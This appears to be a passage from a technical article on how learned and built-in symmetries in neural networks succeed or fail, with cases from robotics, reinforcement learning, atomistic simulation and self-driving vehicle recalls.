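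The network with built-in quarter turns scored 55.60% on the unseen angles, barely better than the network with no symmetry at all. This result is stranger, because every unseen angle is a quarter turn away from an angle in the training range. If the network really gave the same answer after each quarter turn, it should have done about as well on the unseen angles as on the familiar ones. According to the appendix, quarter turns cover only part of the continuous rotation, which can limit performance, but that does not explain such a low score at angles the quarter turns do reach. One possible cause is a later layer that breaks the symmetry of the earlier ones. An engineer could check for broken symmetry by comparing the network's outputs for an image and for the same image rotated by a quarter turn, which should agree up to rounding. Until someone explains the result, it is weak evidence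 against built-in symmetry in general, but good evidence that a symmetric design needs checking in the finished code.

Even a correct generator can reduce accuracy if the method applies it by the wrong amounts. In a synthetic task whose answer repeats every 60 degrees, LieAugmenter found the generator of rotation. When it sampled every angle, its equivariance error was 0.0025 and its mean squared error was 0.021. When it sampled in discrete steps, the equivariance error rose to 0.031 but the mean squared error fell to 0.0034. An ordinary network without augmentation had a mean squared error of 0.0041. Sampling every angle therefore gave the lowest equivariance error of the three networks, but a mean squared error five to six times as high as the other two.

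### A generator that fits only the training data

A simulation of two orbiting bodies shows more fairly what exact symmetry can do. Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained the networks to predict the bodies' next positions and momenta. The first body was in two opposite quadrants of the plane during training and in the other two during testing.

In the new quadrants, a network with exact built-in rotational symmetry had a squared error of 4.6 × 10⁻⁶, although its three runs varied widely. Oracle augmentation gave 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ and LieAugmenter 3.7 × 10⁻⁵. Without augmentation the error was 1.9 × 10⁻², about 4,000 times that of the exact network. The exact network took 21 minutes to train, compared with about 8 for LieAugmenter. Building in the symmetry and augmenting the data both worked here because the laws of the simulation are the same in every direction.

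In that comparison, the researchers had limited the search to transformations that act on each body separately. When they removed the limit, LieAugmenter found a different generator, which mixes the coordinates of the two bodies. They show that it acts as a rotation on this data set and count it as a correct recovery. The equivalence depends on the bodies in the data having equal masses and always being on opposite sides of the centre.

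With a suitable amount w, the generator swaps the two bodies. For equal masses on opposite sides of the centre, this is the same as a half turn. If one body were twice as heavy, it would orbit closer to the centre, and the swap would put it on the lighter body's wider orbit. The result would not be a rotation of the original scene, and the predicted motion would be wrong. The test in the new quadrants could not reveal this error because it used only equal masses in opposite positions.

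The two-body generator is a learned symmetry that holds in a narrower regime than its test suggests. The same problem could arise with a robot's data. For example, if every recorded box has its centre of mass in the middle, a method might learn that pushing the left side mirrors pushing the right side, which would be false for a box with one heavy end.

### What a discovery method returns when there is no symmetry

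Santos-Escriche and colleagues tested what happens when a task is learnable but has no continuous symmetry apart from the trivial one. They drew inputs with five coordinates, each with a different spread, and computed the answers with a fixed random network.

Augerino+ and LieGAN still returned generators, but these were dense, noisy matrices with no clear meaning. LieAugmenter returned matrices with a single dominant entry, which changed from run to run. The researchers propose treating that variation as a warning sign. Their explanation is that the method is not allowed to return "no change", so it returns the simplest change available, and many are equally good.

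The check takes little effort and is worth doing, but the supporting proof assumes that all small transformations violate the task equally, which is rarely true of physical tasks. On the tilted table, small rotations are nearly right, while other distortions of the scene might be badly wrong. The method could then choose rotation in every run, and the designer would see a stable, interpretable generator for a rule that fails over a half turn. Agreement between runs is therefore not enough to accept a generator, although variation is a reason to reject one.

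In the five-coordinate task, prediction error did not reveal that the generator was meaningless. LieAugmenter's mean squared error was 2.0 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ without augmentation, a difference well within the variation between runs.

The result also depends on which data a method compares. LieGAN compares only inputs, so it could accept rotation as a symmetry on a tilted table if pushes were recorded equally in every direction, even though the uphill and downhill distances differ. It could also reject rotation on a level table, where the symmetry holds, if all the recorded pushes were northward. LieAugmenter avoids the first mistake because it uses the outputs, here the distances.

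### Whether learned invariance carries over to new kinds of input

The tests so far used familiar situations moved to new angles or quadrants. A robot also encounters new objects, camera noise and changed lighting. A model that satisfied f(gx) = g f(x) in training may no longer do so when the input x is unfamiliar in these ways.

*In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) measured how far image networks depart from exact symmetry under rotations in steps of 45 degrees. It compared networks trained on rotated copies of images with networks that had the eight rotations built in. The data included handwritten digits and overhead images of ships. The measure averages the gap between the output for each rotated image and the output that exact symmetry would require. Because the average depends on the images chosen, a low value for one set does not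 establish a low value for another.

Kvinge and colleagues found that invariance learned from augmentation carries over "mildly" to images with common corruptions. Some networks also looked invariant on images from an entirely different domain, but the researchers warn that these networks may simply have been insensitive to what was in the images. They also found that networks with random weights could be more invariant than trained ones.

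They also found that augmentation did not tend to make each layer respect the rotation, as a built-in symmetry does. The network as a whole can still be invariant if its later layers cancel differences left by the earlier ones. That cancellation might fail on unfamiliar images, which could explain why the invariance carried over only mildly, but this has not been established.

A more favourable picture of learned symmetry comes from Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*. They took hundreds of pretrained image classifiers and measured how fast each output departs from the rule as a transformation begins:

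rate of departure = derivative, at t = 0, of g_t⁻¹ f(g_t x)

Here g_t is a transformation of size t, such as a shift by t pixels. Larger and more accurate models tended to be more equivariant, whatever their architecture. Transformers were often more consistent under shifts than convolutional networks, even though only the convolutional networks have a built-in rule for shifts.

Gruver and colleagues trace much of the convolutional networks' error to *aliasing*. A convolution handles shifts by whole pixels exactly, but a camera's movement can also shift the image by a fraction of a pixel. When a layer reduces the resolution or applies a nonlinear function, it can create detail too fine for the pixel grid, and that detail reappears as a false coarse pattern that shifts by the wrong amount. The network's response to camera movement can therefore be inexact even if its design is symmetric in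 theory.

The two studies are compatible. Gruver and colleagues compared trained classifiers under very small transformations, whereas Kvinge and colleagues used large rotations, unfamiliar images and untrained networks. A derivative at t = 0 describes only the first step along an orbit. An engineer could conclude that the model follows the rule over a 150-degree rotation only if the derivative were zero at every angle along the way, including angles missing from the data. Gruver and colleagues describe their measure as only a proxy for strict equivariance over large transformations.

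### Built-in against learned symmetry at scale

Models of atoms provide the best recent evidence on whether large networks need built-in symmetry. The energy of an isolated group of atoms does not depend on the group's orientation, so rotational symmetry is exact, and the dispute is only about how well a model's predictions follow it.

Domina and colleagues argue for learning rotational symmetry instead of building it in. They cite results in which networks without built-in symmetry matched or beat those with it on standard benchmarks and scaled better on current hardware. Their own network, PET, is a transformer that learns the symmetry through data augmentation. They consider its symmetry errors in predicting energy negligible compared with its other errors, but acknowledge that such networks may need longer training.

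They also followed PET through 2,000 passes over its training data and found that it learned the rule at different times for different outputs. For roughly the first 20 passes, its outputs barely depended on direction. Then the force predictions quite suddenly began to turn with the atoms. The direction-dependent part of the stress appeared only at about the 200th pass, and the stress predictions had not fully converged by the end. So a robot designer who confirms the symmetry of one output, such as a predicted position, shouldn't assume it for another, such as a contact force.

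Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, used a stricter standard. They checked 64 pretrained models against 14 properties that the true energy of a system must satisfy, including exact invariance to rotation. These tests need no reference calculations because the correct result is known in advance. The rotation error was about the size of numerical rounding error in models with rotational symmetry built in, but larger in models that learned the symmetry from augmented data.

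The two papers reach different conclusions partly because Domina and colleagues compare the symmetry error with the model's total error, while Hänseroth and Dreßler compare it with zero. The stricter comparison matters in long simulations, where a small error that always pushes in the same direction can accumulate. Models with similar reported accuracy differed by two orders of magnitude in the quality that Hänseroth and Dreßler measured. In one case, further training reduced a model's errors against reference data, but its energy surface deteriorated until simulations failed.

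Their tests also show that built-in symmetry can be incomplete. Many atomic models build in rotations but not reflections. In some crystals, mirror symmetry requires a particular sideways stress to be zero, but a model with only rotations built in can predict a nonzero value. The false stress then slowly skews the simulated crystal. Averaging each prediction with the one for the mirrored structure removes the error but doubles the computation.

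The argument for built-in symmetry is weaker for robots than for atoms, because the symmetry may not hold, as on the tilted table. An ordinary network can learn that pushing uphill is different, but only from real uphill pushes. If it trains on rotated copies of downhill pushes, it may become as consistent as a network with built-in rotation and equally wrong about uphill pushes.

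## How a local symmetry error spreads through planning and control

The errors described so far each affect a single prediction. But a robot that plans several moves ahead judges each move partly by the moves that can follow it. A symmetry that fails in one place can therefore distort the robot's decisions in places where it holds.

### Rewards, values and backups

Engineers usually describe a task with many steps as a *Markov decision process*. At each step, the system takes an action a in its current state s, receives a reward R(s, a), and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. The planner gives later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its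 full amount.

The *value* V(s) of a state is the total discounted reward that the system can expect from there if it acts as well as possible. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (average of V(s′) over the possible next states)

V(s) is the largest Q(s, a) over the actions available in state s. A planner can start with a guess for V and apply this equation repeatedly. Each application, called a *backup*, carries information about a goal or a hazard one step back to the states that lead there, and it spreads errors the same way.

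If the rewards and transition probabilities stay the same when g transforms the states and actions together, the optimal value is invariant and the optimal policy is equivariant (*Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Designers therefore build the symmetry into both the network that estimates values and the network that chooses actions.

### How large the error can get

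*Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, by Junwoo Chang and colleagues, gives a bound on the error when the rewards or transitions break the symmetry. It compares the real task with a symmetrised version, in which every reward and transition probability is an average over the transformed copies of the situation. Let ε_R be the largest difference in reward between the two versions. Let ε_P be the largest share of probability that the symmetrised version assigns to the wrong next states. One backup then errs by at most

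δ = ε_R + 2γ V_max ε_P

V_max, the largest reward divided by 1 − γ, is the highest value any state can have. In the worst case, the misplaced probability goes to the best possible state instead of the worst, and their values differ by 2V_max.

The next backup multiplies this error by γ and adds at most δ of new error. The total is at most δ(1 + γ + γ² + …), so the optimal values of the two versions differ by at most δ/(1 − γ).

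Suppose that rewards lie between −1 and 1, γ = 0.99, the rewards are exactly symmetric and ε_P = 0.01. Then V_max is 100, δ is 1.98 and the bound is 198. This bound is almost uninformative, because all values lie between −100 and 100 and so can't differ by more than 200. With ε_P = 0.001, the bound is 19.8.

In general, the bound is useless once ε_P reaches (1 − γ)/γ, which is about 1% in this example. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that in bounds of this kind, the contribution of transition errors grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), and that reward errors matter less. A reward error of 0.01 with no transition error gives a bound of only 1. A shorter planning horizon also gives a better guarantee. With γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.01, the bound is 1.8 out of a possible 20.

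A bound near the trivial limit doesn't show that the actual error is large. The bound is loose partly because it adds a full δ at every step, as if another 1% of the probability were misplaced each time, even after most of it already has been. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) removes this double counting and proves the tightest possible bound for two models that differ by given amounts. The table shows both bounds for rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99.

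| ε_P | Chang and colleagues' bound | Lobel and Parr's bound | Most a robot can lose by using the wrong model's best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 198 | 99.5 | 199 |
| 0.001 | 19.8 | 18.0 | 36.0 |

The last column is twice Lobel and Parr's bound because the wrong model can both overestimate the value of the policy it produces and underestimate the value of the best one. This doubled bound matters more to a designer than the error in the values, but even at ε_P = 0.01 it guarantees almost nothing.

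Lobel and Parr prove that their bound is tight with a two-state example. It can be restated for a robot that works beside a ledge and receives a reward of 1 per step. In one model, the robot stays there forever, and its position beside the ledge is worth 100. In the other, it has a 1% chance of slipping off at each step, after which it receives −1 per step forever, so the same starting position is worth 0.5. A false symmetry could cause an error nearly this large by averaging one unguarded edge with many guarded ones. The example depends on an irreversible failure, so a robot that can recover from its mistakes will usually lose much less.

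Another weakness of ε_P is that it ignores how far the predicted outcome is from the true one. On the tilted table, a model symmetrised over half turns predicts a downhill slide of 6.0 cm half the time and 3.3 cm the other half. The true downhill slide is always 6.0 cm, so ε_P is 0.5. It would still be 0.5 if the uphill slide were 5.9 cm, even though the mistake would then hardly matter. Lobel and Parr mention related bounds for systems whose next state changes smoothly with the current one. Those suit a sliding box better, except near the table's edge, where a difference of a millimetre can determine whether the box falls.

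### What a single obstacle does

Chang and colleagues illustrate a broken symmetry with a robot that has to reach a goal. The state contains only the positions of the robot and the goal. When both positions rotate by 90 degrees, the correct move usually rotates with them, but an obstacle in the room stays where it is. The equivariance is incorrect at the one spot where the rotated move runs into the obstacle. The symmetry would hold if the state also included the obstacle's position and the obstacle rotated with everything else.

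Their 15 × 15 test grid shows how far the effect of one obstacle reaches. The robot earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.01 on each move that doesn't reach it, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. If the task ends at the goal, a state that is k moves from the goal has a value of 2 × 0.99^(k−1) − 1.

Suppose the goal is five moves straight ahead and the next cell holds the grid's only obstacle. Going around it takes seven moves, so the state's value is 0.883 instead of 0.921, a loss of 0.038. Eight moves further back in the same row, the loss is still 0.035. If a planner's model gets the obstacle wrong, its value estimate is therefore off by nearly as much eight moves back as it is beside the obstacle.

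The symmetrised version of this grid averages the obstacle with three open cells, so each of the four is blocked a quarter of the time. The best plan in this version is to push straight ahead and try again after each failure. Its estimated value is 0.915, which differs by only 0.03 from the best achievable value on the real grid. But the real obstacle never moves, so a robot that followed this plan would push against it forever, which is worth −1.

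A trained network would not compute exactly this average, because it learns from the moves the robot happens to make. If the robot often got stuck at the obstacle, an equivariant network could learn to avoid all four cells, including the three open ones.

The formal bound is of no use here. At the obstacle, the symmetrised version gives an impossible move a 75% chance, so ε_P is 0.75 and the bound is 14,850. State values on this grid lie between −1 and 1, so the real gap cannot exceed 2. The bound also depends only on the worst error anywhere, so it would be the same if the obstacle were in a corner that the robot never visits.

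*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* describes an alternative bound with one term for the model's average error on the recorded data and another for the difference between the policy being judged and the policy that collected the data. A low average error is therefore reassuring only while the robot behaves much as it did during recording.

Chang and colleagues also mapped the error on a grid with several obstacles, after adding some randomness to the movements to strengthen the effect. They rotated the goal by 90 degrees, left the obstacles in place and compared the optimal values before and after. The errors were large where the obstacles met their own rotated images, and they spread into open cells. A network with the symmetry built in chose poor moves in some of the affected cells.

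### Switching the symmetry off where it fails

Their remedy is to use the symmetry only where it seems to hold. The method learns where that is while the robot practises:

1. The program stores each move and its outcome.
2. Two networks learn to predict the outcomes. One has the symmetry built in, and the other has no such constraint.
3. The program measures how much the two predictions disagree for each move. Where the symmetry holds, both networks can be right. Where it fails, only the unconstrained network can be.
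4. The program labels a move as symmetry-breaking if the disagreement is unusually large, for example more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean.
5. A third network, the *gate*, learns to predict these labels from the state and action.
6. Where the gate is off, the robot uses a policy and value estimate with the symmetry built in. Where it is on, the robot uses unconstrained ones.

The policy's gate depends only on the state, because the policy's probabilities would be too hard to compute if the gate also depended on the action. The gate is trained to switch on if any action in that state appears to break the symmetry.

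Chang and colleagues prove that the value error falls to zero with an ideal gate. If the gate is imperfect, the error is at most the largest δ among the moves it misses, divided by 1 − γ. A single missed move with ε_P = 0.01 is enough to bring the bound back to 198. There is no proof that the learned gate catches every such move, so the theorem explains why the method could work but doesn't certify a trained robot.

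The threshold also builds in an assumption that broken symmetry is rare. In any set of scores, at most about 31% can be 1.5 standard deviations or more above the mean. On the tilted table, the symmetry fails for most pushes, so this threshold would leave many of them unlabelled. The designer can lower it, but only after realising that the problem is widespread. In the tests, a high threshold worked better for a four-legged robot, and a threshold below the mean worked better for one of the arm tasks. For the most crowded grids, Chang and colleagues instead labelled a fixed share of each batch of moves.

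Videos on the project page for *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* show the gate at work. For a simulated UR5e arm, it switches on near joint limits and singularities. For the four-legged robot, it responds to contact, friction and joint limits. The symmetry could plausibly fail under these conditions, but the videos don't show how many failures the gate misses.

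Both predictors learn from the robot's own moves, so the comparison is most informative in places the robot has visited. Elsewhere, they may disagree because the unconstrained predictor has no data, or they may give the same wrong answer. This limitation matters more when an engineer uses disagreement as an alarm after deployment.

### How well the gate worked

Chang and colleagues compared the gated method with an ordinary network, a strictly equivariant network, and two methods that relax the symmetry everywhere. One, residual pathway priors, combines symmetric and unconstrained features within each layer. The other starts with symmetric layers and learns weights that let the layers depart from the symmetry.

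The grid experiments used layouts with up to 40 obstacles, which fill about 18% of the cells. Each method trained for 100,000 steps with five random seeds. Without obstacles, the gate stayed almost entirely off and the gated method matched the strictly equivariant network. As the number of obstacles grew, the strictly equivariant network's performance fell fastest. The two relaxed methods were only slightly better than the ordinary network, and the gated method did best at every obstacle count.

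It also did best when half of the obstacles became passable at a penalty of 0.5, which broke the symmetry of the rewards instead of the movements. In another test with 40 obstacles, where each move went in the intended direction only 65% of the time, the strictly equivariant network performed reasonably well again. Chang and colleagues attribute this to random slips that sometimes carried the robot past an obstacle. Their explanation fits the single-obstacle example, where one sideways slip would free a robot that would otherwise keep pushing against the obstacle forever.

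The results for simulated robots were more mixed. The three walking and swimming tasks ran for a million steps with eight seeds. The arm tasks used five seeds, with 30,000 steps for the Fetch arm and 500,000 for the UR5e.

| Task | Symmetry | How the gated method did |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Mirror | Learned fastest, but the ordinary network finished slightly higher |
| Ant, a four-legged robot | Quarter turns | Learned fastest and finished highest |
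| Swimmer | Mirror, nearly exact | Finished slightly below the strict network and one relaxed method |
| Fetch arm, fixed hand orientation | 3D rotation | About level with the strict network and one relaxed method |
| UR5e arm, free hand orientation | 3D rotation | Finished highest; the strict network and one relaxed method became unstable or collapsed |

The method clearly finished first in only two of the five tasks, although the paper's caption for these results says it "consistently outperforms all baselines". Its advantage was greatest where the symmetry was badly broken in some places and useful in others. Where the symmetry was nearly exact, the strict network did slightly better. The paper plots these returns as curves, which show the order of the methods more clearly than the size of the differences.

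The gate's ability to detect broken symmetry may not explain all of its good results. In a separate test on the Fetch task, Chang and colleagues replaced the gate with a fixed, equal mixture of the symmetric and unconstrained estimates. The mixture performed about as well as the gate, even though it cannot detect broken symmetry. On the Ant task, it learned erratically but eventually reached reasonable performance.

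The learned-weights method relaxes the symmetry everywhere. For the simulated robots, Chang and colleagues adapted it to their own network instead of reimplementing it in full, so the adapted version's collapse on the UR5e is weak evidence against the original design.

The better approach probably depends on how the symmetry fails. An obstacle causes a large error in a few places, which suits a gate. A slight tilt causes a modest error almost everywhere, so a method that relaxes the symmetry slightly in every state may preserve more of its benefit. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that when something like gravity breaks the symmetry throughout a task, their method mostly falls back on the unconstrained networks and offers little advantage over ordinary learning. The extra networks also make their method slower to train.

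### Force models that do not conserve energy

In planning, the discount factor limits how much repeated errors can add up. A physical simulation has no such limit, because it computes each state from the previous prediction.

Many models of atoms predict the energy of a structure and calculate the force on each atom from the slope of that energy. The forces are then *conservative*, meaning they do no net work when the atoms follow any path back to where they started. Some newer models predict the forces directly. Skipping the slope calculation typically makes a prediction two to three times as fast, but the forces are then not guaranteed to conserve energy.

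Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024), in *The dark side of the forces*, tested how non-conservative forces affect simulations. Conservative forces have their own symmetry, in which a small movement of atom A changes the force on atom B in the same way that a small movement of B changes the force on A. They measured violations of this symmetry on a scale from 0, for fully conservative forces, to 1. A direct-force version of PET, the network that Domina and colleagues studied, scored 0.004 on liquid water. ORB, a general-purpose model, scored 0.015. The direct-force PET's average force error was about 30% higher than the conservative version's.

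These seemingly harmless violations had a severe effect on a simulation. In a run that should have kept its total energy constant, the water heated up by about 7 degrees per picosecond (7 trillion degrees per second) with PET and ten times faster with ORB. At PET's rate, water at 27 °C would pass 100 °C in about ten picoseconds, and useful simulations can last a nanosecond, a hundred times longer. The overall score also didn't show that the violation approached 1 for pairs of atoms far apart, so it had a relatively large effect on movements that involve many atoms at once.

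A thermostat, which adjusts the atoms' speeds to hold the temperature steady, only partly solved the problem. A strong one acting on each atom kept the PET simulation within about 0.1 degrees of its target, but slowed the molecules' diffusion about fivefold. The simulation then had to run longer, which cancelled the speed advantage of predicting forces directly. A gentler thermostat that adjusted all the atoms together kept the average temperature within 0.3 degrees of the target, but the oxygen atoms were 9.9 degrees too hot and the hydrogen atoms 4.4 degrees too cold. With ORB, the average was only 1 degree off, but the oxygen atoms were 70 degrees too cold. Monitoring only the average temperature would have missed both errors.

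Bigi and colleagues consider a network's failure to conserve energy harder to fix than imperfect rotational symmetry. An engineer can teach a network about rotation by adding rotated examples to its training data, but no transformation of the input teaches it to conserve energy. Training can penalize violations of energy conservation, but calculating the full penalty takes about three extra evaluations per atom for every structure.

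The recommended approach combines the two kinds of force. An engineer first trains a model on direct forces, which is faster, and then fine-tunes it to predict an energy whose slope gives conservative forces. During a simulation, the program uses the fast direct forces at most steps and applies a correction from the conservative forces at every eighth step. The results were almost indistinguishable from those of a fully conservative simulation, and the run took only about 20% longer than one with direct forces alone.

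Bigi and colleagues cite related studies with similar findings. Eissler and colleagues (2025) found that the failure to conserve energy worsens in larger systems. Loew and colleagues (2024) found that direct-force models predict the vibrations of crystals poorly. Fu and colleagues (2025) found that a model's test error on single predictions is a better guide to its performance on tasks like these if the model can run stable simulations that conserve energy.

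## Two opposite errors, illustrated by recalled self-driving vehicles

A model can go wrong by treating different situations as the same, or by treating equivalent situations as different. *Excessive invariance* means that the model's output stays the same when the situation changes in a way that matters. *Insufficient invariance* means that the output changes when the situation changes in a way that does not matter. If f is the model, t is the true task and g is the change:

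- Excessive invariance: f(gx) = f(x), although t(gx) ≠ t(x).
- Insufficient invariance: f(gx) ≠ f(x), although t(gx) = t(x).

On the tilted table, the direction-blind predictor is excessively invariant because it predicts the same sliding distance uphill and downhill. A predictor whose output changed with the box's colour would be insufficiently invariant.

Equivariance error measures only how consistently a model follows an assumed symmetry rule, so it can reveal insufficient invariance but not excessive invariance. If the rule is false, a training penalty on this error pushes the model towards excessive invariance.

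A single wrong answer can count as either error, depending on the comparison. Suppose a car should stop in situations A and B and drive on in situation C, but it stops only in A. By driving on in B, the car reacts to the difference between A and B, which shouldn't matter, and fails to react to the difference between B and C, which should. An engineer therefore has to specify the transformation before classifying the error.

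### Why reducing one error can increase the other

Early research on image networks' mistakes focused on insufficient invariance. Researchers had found that changes too small for a person to notice could alter the label a network gave an image, and they looked for ways to make networks resist such changes.

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues showed that image networks also have the opposite fault. They used a network that can run backwards, from its output to an image. The output consists of a score for each class and all the remaining information about the image. They combined the class scores of one image with the remaining information from another and ran the network backwards. The new image looked like the second one but had the first one's class scores. Jacobsen and colleagues traced the fault to the usual training loss,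 which rewards a network for finding enough clues to predict the label but doesn't require it to use all of them. They proposed adding a term to the loss that forces the class scores to carry all the information about the class.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, then found that correcting insufficient invariance can make excessive invariance worse. A common defence trains a network to give the same label to every image within a set distance of a training image. The researchers altered handwritten digits by less than that distance, but enough that people read a different digit. The defended networks kept the old label, and some had a mathematical proof that they would.

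Suppose that a robot's camera produces images of 10,000 pixels, each with brightness between 0 and 1, and that the distance between two images is the square root of the summed squared differences in brightness. A brighter lamp that raises every pixel by 0.1 moves the image a distance of 10. A dark cable across the box's path that changes 50 pixels by 0.8 moves it only about 5.7. If the network must give the same answer for everything within a distance of 10, it cannot respond to the cable. If the engineer reduces the distance to 5, the network can respond to the cable, but the training no longer protects it against the change in lighting.

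The conflict arises because the defence measures harmless and harmful changes on one scale. A network that responded to the cable but not the lamp would make neither error, so not every possible network faces the trade-off. Pang, Lin and colleagues argue in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) that requiring the same answer throughout a neighbourhood overcorrects. They propose local equivariance instead, which lets the output change where the true answer changes. For *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), Rauter, Nocker and colleagues trained a network on both kinds of deceptive image. They report fairly high resistance to both, provided that training mixes the two kinds rather than presenting one after the other. All of this work is on image classifiers, so it suggests what to look for in a vehicle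 but doesn't show how often a vehicle makes either error.

### A bus with a hidden front section

Makers of self-driving vehicles report safety defects as recalls to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, even if the remedy is only a software update. Three such recalls followed collisions that seem to fit the two errors. The filings do not identify which component was learned or show whether anyone had built in a symmetry, so this classification is an interpretation.

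On 23 March 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of an articulated San Francisco city bus. The bus had pulled out of a stop into the car's lane and begun to slow, and the car braked too late. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) lists three conditions for the failure. The software had to detect both sections of the bus at first, the rear section then had to hide the front completely, and the bus had to slow down close to the car within a few seconds. The software could then treat the hidden front as still moving forward and predict that the rear would follow it.

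Two rules fit this account. One is that the rear section follows the front, which is reliable because a joint connects them. The other, a persistence rule, is that a hidden object keeps moving as it did when last seen. This second rule amounts to a symmetry under shifts in time, and it holds only while the object's speed is steady.

Suppose the bus was moving at 6 m/s and slowed by 1.5 m/s every second. A prediction of constant speed would put it 0.75 m too far ahead after one second, 3 m after two and nearly 7 m after three. A following car that relied on this prediction would not brake, even as the actual gap to the bus shrank.

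This is excessive invariance to braking, because the software predicted the same motion for a slowing bus as for one moving at a steady speed. Because the two sections are joined, the motion of each is evidence about the other, so a slowing rear section suggests that the front is slowing too. Cruise did not report whether the software measured the rear section's speed but gave it too little weight, or failed to measure the change at all.

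### A pickup towed backwards at an angle

On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, touched a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards. The tow truck was driving straight along a shared center turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the travel lane to its right. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car touched the same pickup. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes both contacts to a possible error in predicting the pickup's motion.

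The filing specifies that the rearmost axle of the towed vehicle had a significant steering angle. This explains why the pickup stayed out of line. If L is the distance from the hitch to the wheels on the ground, v the speed and θ a small angle between the towed vehicle and the direction of travel, then

rate of change of θ = −(v/L) × (θ − δ)

where δ is the angle at which the wheels are turned. With straight wheels, δ is zero and the vehicle swings back into line, losing about 63% of its remaining angle for every length L that it travels. With turned wheels, it settles at the angle δ and stays there.

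Suppose L is 4 m, the speed 5 m/s and the angle 20 degrees. The towed end sits about 1.4 m to one side. A rule based on ordinary towing would predict an offset of about 10 cm two seconds later, so the lane would seem about to clear. In reality, the offset would still be about 1.4 m.

On this reading, the transformation is turning the towed vehicle's wheels, and the error is excessive invariance, because the software applied the rule for straight wheels to turned ones. Waymo's emphasis on a *persistent* angle and on a vehicle *persistently* failing to track behind the tow truck supports this reading.

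The software may instead have made the opposite error, insufficient invariance. An ordinary vehicle moves in the direction it points, so a predictor may learn that when the body turns, the path turns with it. But a towed pickup goes wherever the tow truck pulls it, whatever its own angle. If the software predicted a path along the pickup's body, it reacted to a change that didn't affect the path. With the same numbers, the predicted path would drift sideways by 3.4 m in two seconds, nearly the width of a lane. Waymo did not disclose the path that its software predicted, which would show which error occurred. Excessive invariance fits the stated conditions somewhat better.

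### An officer hidden by traffic

Waymo's recall 26E087, filed in November 2026, concerns a collision on 8 May that year. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which summarises the filing, officers directing traffic by hand at an intersection signalled the car to stop, and it did. Cross traffic then briefly blocked the car's view of the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved off. It collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

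Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, which relies on the car site Carscoops, adds Waymo's diagnosis that the system recognised the signal correctly but did not adequately maintain it while the officer was out of view. The press accounts draw on the same filing, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm what happened.

Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) probably describes the same event. It reports a collision in Austin in May 2026, at an intersection where police were directing traffic. The Waymo car stopped, entered the intersection after the cross traffic had cleared, and slowed to yield to a passenger car that an officer had directed into it, but the two cars collided. The public copy omits the day of the month and doesn't mention a hidden officer, so the match is not certain. Without the later recall, an engineer reading the report could have taken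 the crash for an ordinary failure to yield.

An officer's command should stay in force until the officer changes it. The transformation here is hiding the officer, and the correct action, waiting, is invariant under it. The car's action changed, so the error is insufficient invariance. The same mistake would count as excessive invariance if the scene were compared with an empty intersection that has no officer. Comparing the scenes before and after the officer was hidden is better, because the car had obeyed the signal while the officer was in view.

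According to Waymo's crash notice, the collision also happened within the system's operational design domain, so a rule about persistence can fail even when a car is operating where its maker intended.

### Why more persistence would not fix both cars

The Cruise car relied too long on old information about something hidden, while the Waymo car at the intersection dropped old information too soon. Suppose a single setting, T, controlled how many seconds the software keeps its last information about anything it can no longer see. T would have to be at least ten if cross traffic hides an officer for ten seconds, but less than two if a bus brakes two seconds after its front disappears. No value works for both, and changing T in either direction makes one of the cars more dangerous.

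Tramèr and colleagues found the same conflict in image networks, and the engineer can resolve it in the same way, by treating the two changes separately. A command can last until an officer cancels it, though it also needs some way to expire in case the officer leaves without doing so. The car should treat an estimate of speed as less certain with every second and revise it using new evidence, such as the motion of the bus's visible rear section. If the bus could brake at up to 3 m/s², its hidden front might be as much as 6 m short of the predicted position after two seconds.

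The public accounts don't indicate that either company used a single setting like this. The example shows only why an engineer who fixes one error should test for the other.

### Other explanations for the collisions

In their filings on the 2023 collisions, Cruise and Waymo marked the cause of the defect "not reported", and the press accounts of recall 26E087 do not identify a faulty component. The same facts fit several explanations that involve no learned symmetry.

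*Tracking* software estimates where each object is and how fast it is moving. Trackers commonly carry a hidden object forward at its last known speed, using hand-written equations. Such a tracker could have caused the Cruise failure without any learning. Cruise attributed the collision to "prediction of the unique movements of articulated vehicles", which suggests the predictor was at fault, but a predictor relies on the speed the tracker supplies. The car's logs could show whether the tracker detected the rear section slowing. If it did, the fault lay in how the predictor used that information.

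Cruise also reported that it released the responsible part of the software on 12 January 2023. A programming change or a retrained model in that release could explain the failure.

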